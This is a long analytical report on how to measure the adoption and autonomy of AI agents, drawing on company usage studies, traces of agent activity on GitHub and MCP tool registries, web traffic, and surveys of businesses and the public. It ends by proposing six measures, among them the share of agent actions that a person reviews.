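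The study leaves out non-interactive use, such as sessions that a script starts with no one present. Anthropic describes this use as a substantial share of activity. People probably direct these sessions least, so the averages likely understate how independently Claude Code works overall.

Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index, one of a series of reports on how people use Claude, compares Claude Code with Claude's chat product and Cowork, an agent for general office work. Claude rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how much it had decided on its own, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork combined. About a third of the difference arose because people used the products to make different things, and the rest because they delegated more of the same tasks in Claude Code. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13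 rounds in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

Claude Code users run the most capable models far more often, but that doesn't explain the gap, because Claude Code was still 0.26 points ahead among conversations that used the mid-range model, Sonnet. This is good evidence that autonomy differs between products that use the same model, but weaker evidence that the product causes the difference, since people who want to hand over a whole article may choose Claude Code for that reason. Perplexity's comparison of paired requests dealt with this problem better because it held the user constant.

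The Economic Index scale and the one for API tool calls share the word "autonomy" but measure different things. Translation gets one of the lowest ratings on the Economic Index scale because the original text largely determines the output. An agent that translated incoming documents all night unsupervised could still score high on the API scale, as the routine system checks do.

### The claim of a deployment overhang

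Anthropic concludes from the February study that models can handle significantly more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If this is right, users or product designers could quickly increase autonomy by loosening the controls, even without better models.

Anthropic thinks turn length depends on users and their work as well as on the models' ability. One piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If only ability mattered, one would expect a jump with each new model. But people don't all switch models on the same day, and they need time to learn what a new one can do. Anthropic's chart also shows a seven-day average, which would blur a jump. jellyfishresearch separated the models and found that the longest turns for Claude Opus 4.7 went above 150 minutes soon after it appeared, then settled at around 90, within the range of the previous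 model. That fits Anthropic's view, but these figures include idle time, so it is hard to be sure.

Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention can therefore go along with better results. Autonomy and ability may have risen together, so these figures don't show an overhang, which would require autonomy to lag behind ability.

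Anthropic also mentions METR's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The large gap between this and the median turn of 45 seconds is a poor measure of the overhang. The five hours are a person's working time, and an agent ten times as fast would need only 30 minutes, which is less than the longest turns in Claude Code already take. The median isn't informative either, because most requests are small, such as correcting a misspelt button, and take little time even when the user isn't holding the agent back.

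The stakes also differ between the two measurements, since METR's tasks have no real consequences. A programmer whose company would lose money if the agent broke its website has good reason to check on an agent that fails half the time. Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't attempt to reason across the two metrics, but it concludes that together they suggest users give models less latitude than the models can handle.

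Some of Anthropic's other findings suggest a smaller overhang. In an earlier survey of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic found that they used Claude in 60% of their work, but most thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. These people knew the models well and had every encouragement to use them. The study of 400,000 sessions also suggests that human direction still matters. In comparisons of similar work, Anthropic found clear evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions and in 28–33% of sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise. If users' guidance contributes to success, removing it could make results worse.

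In the Economic Index's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people who delegated more also thought that AI could do more of their work. Anthropic offers two explanations. People may discover what the model can do by handing over whole tasks, in which case more cautious users are probably underestimating it. Or people who already think highly of AI may be more willing to delegate.

Some overhang is plausible, since people surely take time to discover what a new model can do, but none of this evidence shows how large it is. A better test would assign the same jobs at random to agents that check in with a person and agents that don't, then compare the quality of the finished work and how much harm the mistakes do.

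### Agent hours inside Anthropic

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, were working six times as many hours as the company's employees. The ratio was 19 to 1 in the research organisations, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

Anthropic calculated employee hours by assuming that every employee works 40 hours a week, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*. For agent hours, the company added up the running time of every agent and subagent (a helper that an agent starts for part of a job), including time spent generating text and using tools but excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. A ratio of six agent hours to one employee hour therefore means 240 agent hours a week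 for each employee. If employees actually worked 60 hours a week, the ratio would be four.

Agent hours are also a poor measure of output. If an agent splits a job among five subagents that each work for 20 minutes, the total rises by 100 minutes. Diario TI cautions that the ratio doesn't compare equivalent work and doesn't mean that agents produce six times as much value.

The August ratio is not directly comparable with an earlier milestone. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* quotes the company's statement that agent hours first exceeded human hours in March 2026. That total included both autonomous and interactive agents, but the August ratio covers only interactive ones. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an article in Fortune, presents the two figures as one series. This probably understates the growth, since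 including autonomous agents' hours in August would raise the ratio above six.

Session length can overstate how long agents worked independently, because about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person's input. A ten-hour session would typically contain about two hours of work. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. But the waiting time doesn't measure how often agents needed help, because it also includes time when an agent had finished its job and was waiting for another.

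The ratio limits how closely people can supervise. At six agent hours for every human hour, an employee who did nothing but watch agents could spend ten minutes on each hour of agent work, or about three minutes at the research organisations' ratio of 19 to 1. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Instead, employees increasingly build tools to monitor the agents. Such "meta-work", which also includes writing instructions and coordinating agents, grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring.

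Agent hours don't measure how good that monitoring is. Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public should also be able to see how well AI companies oversee agents' actions on their own systems. It has published a first set of figures about itself and plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations enough access to its systems and data to monitor them.

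## Public traces: published tools, code repositories and web traffic

Outsiders can count some agent activity without access to companies' records. Developers publish tools for agents to use, coding agents often sign their changes to open-source software, and websites log requests from programs that identify themselves. Each trace covers only part of what agents do, and a change in a product's settings can make that trace appear or disappear.

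### Tools that developers publish for agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, is a standard format for connecting language models to tools. A developer writes a program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools, such as one for listing a user's appointments and one for adding new ones. Any agent that supports the protocol can then use these tools.

Stein collected public MCP servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of such servers. A language model removed documentation and unrelated code, leaving 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, for instance by searching for concert tickets. Reasoning tools analyse data. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending cryptocurrency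 or clicking buttons on a web page. Fourteen experts each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

Action tools made up only 36% of published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Downloads are a better measure of use than the number of published tools, because some published tools may have no users. However, Stein could find download figures for only 3,854 of the servers.

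The figures also count installations of a server, not calls to a tool, and treat each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has nine tools that edit documents and one that reads them, 1,000 people who install it only to read documents are counted as 9,000 uses of action tools and 1,000 uses of perception tools. The figures also depend on how often a server is reinstalled. A company that installs a server with its coding agent on 500 new virtual machines a day could add 500 downloads a day, while someone who installs that server once and uses it for a year adds one.

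Even so, a shift this large is probably real, and it was even larger among tools from registered companies, from 21% to 71%. But it concerns what agents are equipped to do, not how much freedom users give them.

Published tools may be most useful as an early sign of features that major AI products may later add. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their chat products four and eight months later, respectively. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. That is a 34-fold increase, but the number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold, so payment servers seem to have grown at about the same rate as the rest.

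The data leave out private tools and the ready-made connections inside chatbots. Stein expects the method to stop working if agents start writing their own tools as they need them. The share of new servers with visible AI help in their code rose from 6% to 62% in 13 months, which suggests a move in that direction.

### How coding agents sign their work

Programmers save changes to a shared project in batches called commits, each with an author and a short message. On GitHub, someone who wants others to look over a set of commits before they join the project opens a pull request. A coding agent can leave evidence in several places:

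- The author's name may be the agent's own account.
- The commit message may have a line naming the agent as co-author, with its user as the main author.
- The pull request may carry a label with the agent's name, or come from a branch (a working copy of the project) whose name follows the agent's usual pattern.
- The project may contain instructions for agents, in files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. These show that someone set up an agent, but not which code it wrote.

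The number of agent commits found can depend heavily on the evidence used. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million code repositories. In the archive's October 2025 version, they found 28,154 commits by searching for Claude Code's own account. That was 3.3% of the 850,157 they found when they also searched for signatures in commit messages.

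The leading agent also depends on whether commits or pull requests are counted. Khosravani and Mockus compared their archive of commits with a separate catalogue of pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests in the catalogue but only 843 commits in the archive, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. Khosravani and Mockus attribute the difference to how people use the products. Codex's cloud version works through pull requests, and projects often squash all the commits in a pull request into one, which can erase the agent's name. Claude Code usually commits directly.

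Searches can also produce false matches, such as a person named Claude. In Khosravani and Mockus's hand-checked samples, 75% of matches on commit messages were correct in the October 2025 archive and 90.5% in the April 2026 one. Other researchers' rules produce fewer false matches. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) checked about 400 matches of each type (files, commits and pull requests) and judged about 1% or fewer to be clearly wrong, and with rules this careful, missing agents' work is a bigger problem than false matches.

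### Shares of projects and shares of commits

Robbes and colleagues looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 recently active GitHub projects, each with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. On February 21, 2026, 22.2% had a trace. Their higher estimate, 28.7%, allows for projects that use agents without leaving a trace. It assumes that projects using agents are equally likely to have signed commits whether or not they have instruction files. In the April figures, for example, about 65% of projects with instruction files had signed commits, compared with 13.8% of those without. Dividing 13.8% by 0.65 gives an estimate that about 21% of projects without instruction files used agents.

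*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes et al., 2026) estimated that 15–19% of projects used coding agents in mid-October 2025. The range had risen steadily to 26–33% by April 2026. But this measure can hardly fall, because a project with a single agent-signed commit from early 2025 still counts as a user of agents a year later.

*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) puts April adoption at 72–76% among projects created after late August 2025. The study includes only projects with at least 100 commits, which may inflate this estimate because an agent helps a young project reach 100 commits sooner. Suppose 300 of 1,000 new projects use agents. If 60% of those and 10% of the others reach 100 commits, the sample would contain 180 projects with agents and 70 without, showing 72%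 adoption when the true figure was 30%. The study acknowledges this possible bias but cannot quantify it.

Shares of commits are much lower. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the packages that other software depends on most. Signed commits rose from 0.48% of all commits in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. Over the same period, the share of active repositories with at least one signed commit that month rose from 2.4% to 15.4%. Unlike Robbes and colleagues' measure, this one would fall if projects stopped using agents.

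The choice of projects affected the result more than the choice of signatures. In the first half of 2026, the same two kinds of signature appeared in 3.57% of these repositories' commits but in 0.54% of commits to 15 large projects that the analyst firm RedMonk selected. A few owners can also dominate an average. The rate for packages for Microsoft's .NET platform was 6.84%, but it fell to 0.88% when repositories belonging to Microsoft and related organisations were excluded.

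Nearly all the growth came from commits that declared an agent's assistance, which rose from 0.08% to 4.92%. The share with an agent as the author barely changed, from 0.40% to 0.41%. This split doesn't show whether agents were helping or working independently, because Claude Code, which supplied most of the declarations, normally lists itself as co-author even when it wrote every line.

Other counts use different samples. AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) covers all public commits on GitHub. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,226 busy, long-running projects that had each received at least one pull request from an agent. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) samples the newest public pull requests.

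| Source | What it counts | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbes and colleagues | Established projects with any trace of an agent | 15–19% (October 2025) | 26–33% (April 2026) |
| *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* | Signed commits in widely used packages | 0.48% (August 2025) | 5.32% (July 2026) |
| AI Focus | Claude Code's share of all public commits | 0.7% (September 2025) | 4.5% (March 2026) |
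| Horikawa and colleagues | Claude Code's share of commits in the selected projects | 0.3% (July 2025) | 10.8% (August 2026) |
| Amplifying | Signed pull requests among the 1,990 newest | None | 17.8% (November 2026) |

The four series with an earlier figure for comparison all rise, but their levels can't be combined. Even raw counts of Claude Code commits differ widely. Khosravani and Mockus found 886,122 for the five months to April 2026, while AI Focus counted 2.6 million in a single week in March. Khosravani and Mockus's archive misses many recent commits and removes duplicate copies of projects, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

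Amplifying's own figures also differ. In its October count, which covered only 32 programming languages, 30.1% of pull requests were signed. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* notes that its large estimates can vary by 30 to 40% between runs.

### When agents do not sign

Users can replace Claude Code's signature with any text they like and turn Cursor's off. If false matches are rare, then

visible share = true share × proportion of agent work that is signed

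Removing signatures therefore always makes the visible share too low, but it can bend a trend either way:

| | True share | Proportion signed | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Use doubles, but fewer people sign | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Use stays the same, but fewer people sign | 10% | 40% | 4% |

Reading the table from the last row to the first shows the opposite mistake, in which visible use doubles because a product has started signing commits by default. Something like this happened with Cursor, which, according to Amplifying, signed almost no commits before February 2026 and then about a million a month. Horikawa and colleagues note that Microsoft's code editor changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases.

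Nobody knows what proportion of agent commits are signed, but projects with instruction files allow a rough estimate. In April 2026, 65% of Robbes and colleagues' older projects with such files, and 73% of the newer ones, also had signed commits. Khosravani and Mockus found 64% for projects with Claude's files, and the figure for the widely used packages was 65%. If two thirds of agent commits were signed, Horikawa and colleagues' 10.8% would mean a true share of about 16%. The proportion signed could be lower than two thirds, because these figures count any project with even one signed commit, or higher, because some projects without signed commits may have set up an agent that was never used.

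Other evidence points to hidden agent work. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports that at least 5% of pull requests labelled as human in one large dataset disclose AI authorship. Robbes and colleagues found that the median "human" commit added 10 lines in older projects and 29 in new ones. They consider it implausible that people had become so much more productive, and suspect unsigned agent work. That is probably part of the explanation, but people also tend to add code in larger pieces when starting a project than when maintaining one.

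Horikawa and colleagues tested whether agents' unsigned commits can be recognised from their content. They hid the signatures on commits and trained programs to tell agents' commits from people's. In a typical batch of 1,000 commits, 59 were by agents. The detector that was most precise on the full test would flag about 88 commits in such a batch, of which 29 would be by agents, and would miss the other 30 agent commits. Using the number of flags as an estimate would therefore overstate agent activity by about 50%, even though the detector missed about half of it.

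The detectors relied mainly on length. Claude Code's typical commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people in the same projects. Among commits of similar size, one detector was little better than chance at identifying Claude Code's. A product update that shortened the messages could therefore look like a fall in use. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detection can't replace signatures.

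A signature that changes form can also make an agent disappear from the count. Amplifying's weekly figures for Copilot's agent fell from about 45,000 pull requests in December 2025 to 170 in late November 2026, and those for Google's agent Jules fell from 13,700 to 9. Broken detection is a more likely explanation than a real decline, because two competing products are unlikely to have lost nearly all their users at once, and Amplifying's commentary still describes Jules as rising and Copilot as having halved. Amplifying nevertheless calls Copilot's decline real because it counts that agent's account exactly.

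### Visits to websites

When a program requests a web page, it normally sends a name that identifies it. Operators of AI systems often use separate names for separate jobs. OpenAI's GPTBot, for example, collects pages for training models, while ChatGPT-User fetches pages when someone using ChatGPT needs them.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, uses these declared purposes to sort AI bots into groups, including training, search and "user action". Search bots build an index in advance, while user-action bots respond to a particular person's request. In July 2025, ChatGPT-User made nearly three quarters of the user-action requests. Its traffic followed a daily cycle, which is consistent with people's requests driving it.

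In 2025, people made 43.5% of requests for web pages, AI bots 4.2% and other bots 47.9%, according to PPC Land's report on Cloudflare's review of the year. Google's main crawler, which serves both search and AI training, made another 4.5%. Requests that AI bots made in response to users' actions grew more than 15-fold during the year, according to Search Engine Land.

User-action bots were still a small part of AI traffic. *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's public data, puts search and user action together at 11.9% of AI crawlers' requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3.1% a year earlier. Most of that rise came from search, while user action went from about 1.8% to 3.7%. If AI bots and Google's crawler together still made 8.7% of all page requests, as in 2025, user-action bots would account for about 0.3% of all page requests.

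This figure is a poor measure of agents because it includes chatbots that only look up a page to answer a question and misses agents that operate an ordinary browser without identifying themselves. *FP-Agent* (2026) classifies these browsing agents separately from assistants that fetch pages on demand.

Researchers are trying to identify browsing agents by their fingerprints, such as how a program connects to a site and how it behaves on the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a classifier that uses such fingerprints, with 30 volunteers and three conventional crawlers for comparison. The crawlers were easy to distinguish because they didn't run the pages' scripts. Telling agents from people across the web would be much harder because agents are rare. If 3 visits in 1,000 came from agents and a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of human visits, it would flag about 10 human visits for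 every 3 agent visits.

The security company Imperva put automated programs at 51% of web traffic in 2024 and above 53% in 2025. These figures can't substitute for a measure of AI agent traffic because, as *terms.txt* (2026) points out, they cover every kind of bot and don't isolate AI agents.

### Spread, depth and the dominance of coding

The share of projects with any trace of an agent measures spread among projects rather than people. In Robbes and colleagues' sample of new projects, one developer had 110 repositories with agent traces, more than Microsoft. Tool downloads also mainly indicate spread, though repeated installations inflate them. Web request counts reflect both spread and depth of use, because an agent that compares 50 hotels can make 50 requests for one user.

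There is less evidence on how heavily projects use agents once they have adopted them. One measure is the share of commits that agents sign. Among the projects where Robbes and colleagues measured this, agents had signed more than 20% of commits in 41% of new projects and 21% of older ones. This share doesn't show how independently the agents worked. Amplifying offers partial evidence on that by checking who reviewed agents' pull requests before they were merged. Of 268 pull requests from the summer of 2026, 44% had a human reviewer other than the author. For the rest, whoever started the agent may still have read its work first.

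Coding dominates nearly all the publicly visible data. Repositories contain code by definition, and in Stein's data software and other IT work accounts for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. Stein's sample leans towards developers, and the share was about 80% on Smithery, which also records the use of servers that don't need to be downloaded. In a sample of tool calls from Anthropic's own records, software engineering accounted for only about half. The measures aren't equivalent, but a lower share in private records is to be expected, because programmers publish much of their work and most other professions don't. None of these counts includes an agent that processes a firm's invoices through a private connection.

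## Surveys of firms and the public

Surveys can detect agents that leave no public trace, such as one that handles a firm's invoices. But they only work if respondents know which of their software counts as an agent. Most official statistical agencies haven't asked about agents, and the consultancies that have get answers that are hard to compare.

### Official statistics count AI, not agents

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Its main question on AI, as given in *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (Census Bureau, 2025), was "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" In November 2025 the bureau broadened this to use "in any of its business functions". *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Census Bureau, 2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. The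 sample is very large, but most firms don't reply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses, roughly 10% of those contacted, responded during the months when the bureau added extra questions on AI.

The Census Bureau's questionnaire lists "virtual agents" as an example of AI, but this probably means chatbots, since a draft of the first set of extra questions, *Proposed Supplement Questions*, had "Virtual agents or chat bots" as a single answer. The second set no longer includes that answer, because the bureau replaced the question about types of technology (Census Bureau, *Non-Substantive Change Request*, 2025). A firm that uses AI to polish its emails and a firm whose agents order its stock would therefore both just answer yes.

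The bureau comes closest to measuring agency when it asks firms whether AI performed a task that an employee used to do, helped an employee with a task, or introduced a new task. Bonney and colleagues report that 66% of firms used AI only to help employees. The question is a poor substitute for one about agents, because a program that translates a document in one pass can take over an employee's task without planning or using tools. The regular questions that the bureau proposed in September 2026 cover generative AI and its effects on staffing, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), whose summary does not mention agents.

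The Census Bureau's household survey also lists "virtual agents" only as an example of AI, so it doesn't measure their use separately. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55% of US workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work.

European surveys don't count agents separately either. In June 2026, 35% of UK businesses with at least ten employees used AI, up from about 12% in late 2023, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The ONS breaks this down by technology, with large language models at 18% and robotics at 2%, but a coding agent would presumably count as a language model, just as a chatbot does. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, by what the AI does. In 2025, 11.8% of EU businesses used it to analyse written language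 and 8.8% to generate language. An agent that reads suppliers' emails and replies to them could be counted in both categories without being identified as an agent.

### When a government did ask about agentic AI

For its *AI Adoption Research*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) surveyed 3,500 businesses with five or more employees by telephone between February and May 2025. Interviewers asked whoever was responsible for technology about several AI technologies, including "agentic AI", and whether the business was "currently using it (including piloting)", planned to use it, or had no plans to. Only 16% of businesses used any AI, and 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses.

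Even this low figure may include a lot of older technology. DSIT defines agentic AI as systems that autonomously perform tasks, make decisions and take actions, and gives autonomous vehicles and robotic process automation as examples. The latter is software that usually follows fixed rules to do repetitive office work, such as copying figures from one form to another.

Two of the results fit this suspicion. Among businesses that used AI or planned to, agentic AI was most common in the group that combines farming, mining, manufacturing and energy, at 12%, slightly ahead of information and communication at 10%. Of the businesses with agentic AI, 13% said they had used it for more than two years, so they would have started by the spring of 2023, when programs like AutoGPT were just appearing. But the survey found only 59 users of agentic AI, so the 13% represents about eight businesses.

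DSIT's researchers also interviewed 100 of the businesses at length. Few interviewees had heard of agentic AI, and very few could explain how it worked. Yet all 20 businesses that tested the questionnaire beforehand had said its questions were clear, so people can evidently find a question clear without knowing what it refers to.

### What the consultancies found

Deloitte surveyed 501 senior leaders of US companies in five industries between April and June 2026. According to News Anyway, 42% said their organisations were testing small numbers of agents, 43% were expanding their use across the business, and 15% had systems of several agents in full production.

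These shares add up to 100%, so they don't include companies without agents. Deloitte either surveyed only companies that already had agents or left the others out of the percentages. The 15% is therefore a share of companies that use agents, and can't be applied to US companies in general. If every firm using AI in the Census Bureau's data had agents, and these firms were at the same stages as Deloitte's, only about 3% of US firms would be running agents at scale.

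McKinsey's 2026 survey found that about two in ten organisations were scaling up their use of agents. The share rose from 27% to 40% among large firms but stayed at 22% among smaller ones, so the overall trend depends heavily on the mix of firms. The combined share would rise from 23% to about 26% if a fifth of the sample were large firms, and from 24.5% to 31% if half were.

EY (2026) surveyed 18,152 adults in 23 markets. In the previous six months, 84% had used AI, and 16% had used AI systems that "act without human intervention". EY also reports that 10% had used AI agents to buy things, 11% let AI refill shopping carts or handle banking tasks, and 9% had used self-driving vehicles or autonomous taxis. If the 16% consists of people who did at least one of these things, excluding vehicles would leave between 11% and 16%. Some of the remaining uses may be simple automation, such as standing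 orders that refill a shopping cart.

EY gave every market the same weight, so Ireland counts as much as India. In the eight markets with the most AI use, which include India and mainland China, 24% of respondents had used autonomous AI. Weighting by population would raise the average well above 16%, though in those two countries the sample represents only people with internet access.

| Survey | Who answered | What was counted | Result |
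|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, 2025 | Technology leads at UK businesses | Using or piloting agentic AI | About 1% |
| Deloitte, 2026 | Senior leaders at US companies | Several agents in full production | 15% |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Organisations | Scaling up the use of agents | About 20% |
| EY, 2026 | Adults in 23 markets | Any use in six months of AI that acts without human intervention | 16% |

The last three results are similar only by coincidence. One is a share of companies that already have agents, another is a share of organisations, and the third is a share of people, some of whom may have used only a driverless taxi.

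All three consultancies advise companies on AI, so they benefit if executives think the subject is urgent. That doesn't necessarily mean they exaggerate adoption, because telling clients they are unprepared helps sell advice as much as telling them their competitors are ahead. Deloitte, for example, also found that only 5% of organisations considered their business processes highly prepared for agents. The consultancies' commercial interest is clearer in how they present their results. EY headed its press release with the claim that autonomous AI "is no longer theoretical", though 84% of its respondents had not used any in the previous six months.

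Forecasts deserve more caution than reports of current use. In a separate Deloitte study of 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, 74% expected their companies to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. Businesses can be good at predicting their own use of AI over a short period. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, written for the Federal Reserve, Allen (2026) found that about 9% of US firms said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use by the end of June was in line with that. But those firms were predicting whether they would use AI at all, which is easier to judge than what will count as "moderate" use of agents.

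### What people take "agent" to mean

Companies that sell or advise on agents disagree on what an agent is. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares their definitions. All of them require some autonomy, but they differ on whether an agent needs memory, planning, learning or even a language model. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, but McKinsey has written that anyone who has used a customer-service chatbot, or asked a model for a sonnet, already knows "a rudimentary version of AI agents". An executive who learned the word from McKinsey could therefore report using agents, while one who has the same software but learned the word from OpenAI would not.

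Survey results can depend heavily on whether respondents count chatbots as agents. Suppose that 10 firms in 100 have an agent that carries out tasks itself, 60 have only a chatbot, and 30 have neither. The share of firms that report using agents is 10% if no firm counts chatbots, but 40% if half of the firms with only a chatbot call it an agent.

Sellers can also change survey answers by relabelling their products. CSIS warns that some vendors call basic automation an "agent" to make modest tools look transformational, while others call powerful systems simple assistants to avoid scrutiny. If the suppliers in the example above renamed their chatbots, and the share of chatbot-only firms reporting an agent rose from a quarter to a half, reported use would rise from 25% to 40% even though no firm's software had changed. Relabelling very likely happens, given how loosely companies use the word.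 But CSIS doesn't count relabelled products, so there is no good basis for correcting survey results.

### Who answers, and about what

Surveys of AI use in general give very different figures depending on who is asked. Allen compares three from late 2025, which found that about 18% of US firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms whose executives said they had adopted AI. Allen attributes most of the difference to what each survey counts. Large firms are more likely to use AI and employ far more people, so the share of firms using AI is much lower than the share of people who work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting firms by employment raises the share using AI from 18% to 32% within a single survey, the Census Bureau's for the winter of 2025–26.

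Executives and their staff may also know different things. A technology manager may be unaware that a programmer has installed a coding agent, and DSIT acknowledges that its survey can't detect AI that staff use unofficially. Allen suggests that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use because it makes a company look efficient, but says this needs more research. Such pressure would affect Deloitte's survey of senior leaders more than a survey of ordinary workers.

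Survey results also depend on which stage of use is counted. A company that tried one agent for a week last month would count as a user in DSIT's survey and fall among the 42% who are testing in Deloitte's, but it wouldn't count as scaling in McKinsey's. Among DSIT's users of agentic AI, 16% were still running a pilot. A question about any use in the past six months, like EY's, will also give a higher figure than one about weekly use. As agents become familiar, the share of people who have ever tried one could approach 100% while regular use stays low, so questions about a short, recent period are better for tracking spread.

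### Asking what the software did

The simplest remedy is to describe the behaviour and leave out the label, so that respondents don't have to decide what counts as intelligent. The questionnaire for Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) does this with household devices. It explains that some thermostats use AI to learn a home's heating and cooling patterns and adjust the temperature on their own, then asks whether the respondent has one.

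*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, 2025), a study of practitioners that covers how agents are built and supervised, suggests better questions to ask organisations. Someone who works on a system can report what it can change, or how many steps it takes before a person checks it, and those answers mean the same thing however the product is marketed. They concern depth more than spread, though, because people who work on agents can't report how many other firms have none.

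Surveys of ordinary firms can also ask about supervision. DSIT asked businesses how much people oversee their AI's output or decisions, and 67% reported significant input or checking, while 2% reported none. But most of these businesses used AI to produce text, so "checking" may often have meant reading a draft before sending it. The question would be a better measure of autonomy if it covered only AI that takes actions.

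A question for workers could combine the two approaches:

> In the last seven days, did an AI tool do a job for you at work by making changes itself, such as editing files, sending messages or placing orders, without you specifying each step? If this happened more than once, please answer for the most recent time.
>
> - No
> - Yes, and a person approved every change beforehand
> - Yes, and a person approved some of the changes beforehand
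> - Yes, and nobody approved the changes beforehand
> - Not sure

A programmer who pastes a chatbot's suggested fix into a program would answer no, even if the chatbot's maker sells it as an agent. A programmer whose coding agent asks before each edit would choose the second answer, and one who leaves the agent running overnight would probably choose the fourth. The share of people answering yes would measure how far agents have spread, and the split among the yes answers would give some indication of how autonomously they are used.

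The question would still miss some agents. Staff at the online shop might not think of the returns bot as doing a job for them, so the survey would need a separate question for the business to count it. An agent that spends an hour reading websites and then writes a report wouldn't count either, because it changes nothing, even if it planned a long series of steps. Respondents could also include tools the question isn't meant to cover, such as a spelling corrector. To check how people interpret the question, researchers could ask them in a trial to describe the job they had in mind. This would reveal misunderstandings that DSIT's 20 businesses didn't know they had.

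## Which measures together would show that agentic systems are spreading

Even a well-worded survey question is better at measuring how many people use agents than how much the agents do. Company records have detail on how much agents do but omit rivals' products, and public traces consist mostly of code. A small set of measures from several sources, published side by side and never averaged, would be more informative than any one of these sources. The six measures below are a proposal, and no single source could supply them all.

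### Six measures

These measures first need a rule for which tasks count as agentic. One workable rule is to count a task if the system made at least two tool calls and chose the second after seeing the result of the first, without a person specifying the second call. This includes a coding agent that reads an error message and then opens the file at fault, but not a chatbot that looks up one train time. It also includes some simple tasks, such as a chatbot searching again because its first search found nothing, but the measures of depth would show how simple they are.

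| Measure | How to calculate it | What it tracks | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | Adults for whom an agent did at least one task in the past week, out of all adults | Spread | Statistical agencies; AI companies for their own customers |
| Share of tasks | Agentic tasks, out of all tasks that people give to AI systems | Spread | AI companies |
| Range of occupations | Number of occupations in which at least 10% of workers used an agent in the past week | Spread | Labour force surveys; AI companies that know customers' job titles |
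| Independent steps per task | Tool calls that no person specified, per agentic task | Depth | AI companies, where they can follow a whole job |
| Share of actions reviewed by a person | Actions that someone approved beforehand or checked afterwards, out of all actions that change something | Depth (a fall means more autonomy) | Firms that deploy agents; AI companies for approvals inside their own products |
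| Share of actions that are hard to undo | Payments, sent messages, permanent deletions and so on, out of all actions that change something | Depth, in the sense of what people entrust to agents | AI companies; banks, email services and others whose systems agents use |

AI companies can supply some of the data on occupations. Among the OpenAI business customers for which Johnston and colleagues had good job-title data, the median firm had titles for 84.2% of its workers. But these firms were a selected group of paying customers, so a labour force survey would be a better source of data on the working population.

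The last two measures are much more useful in combination. Suppose agents take a million actions, 70% of which people review and 1% of which are hard to undo. The number of actions that are both unreviewed and hard to undo could be zero, if people check every payment and skip the trivial edits, or 10,000, if they check the edits and skip the payments. The two percentages are the same in both cases, so whoever holds the records should also publish this number.

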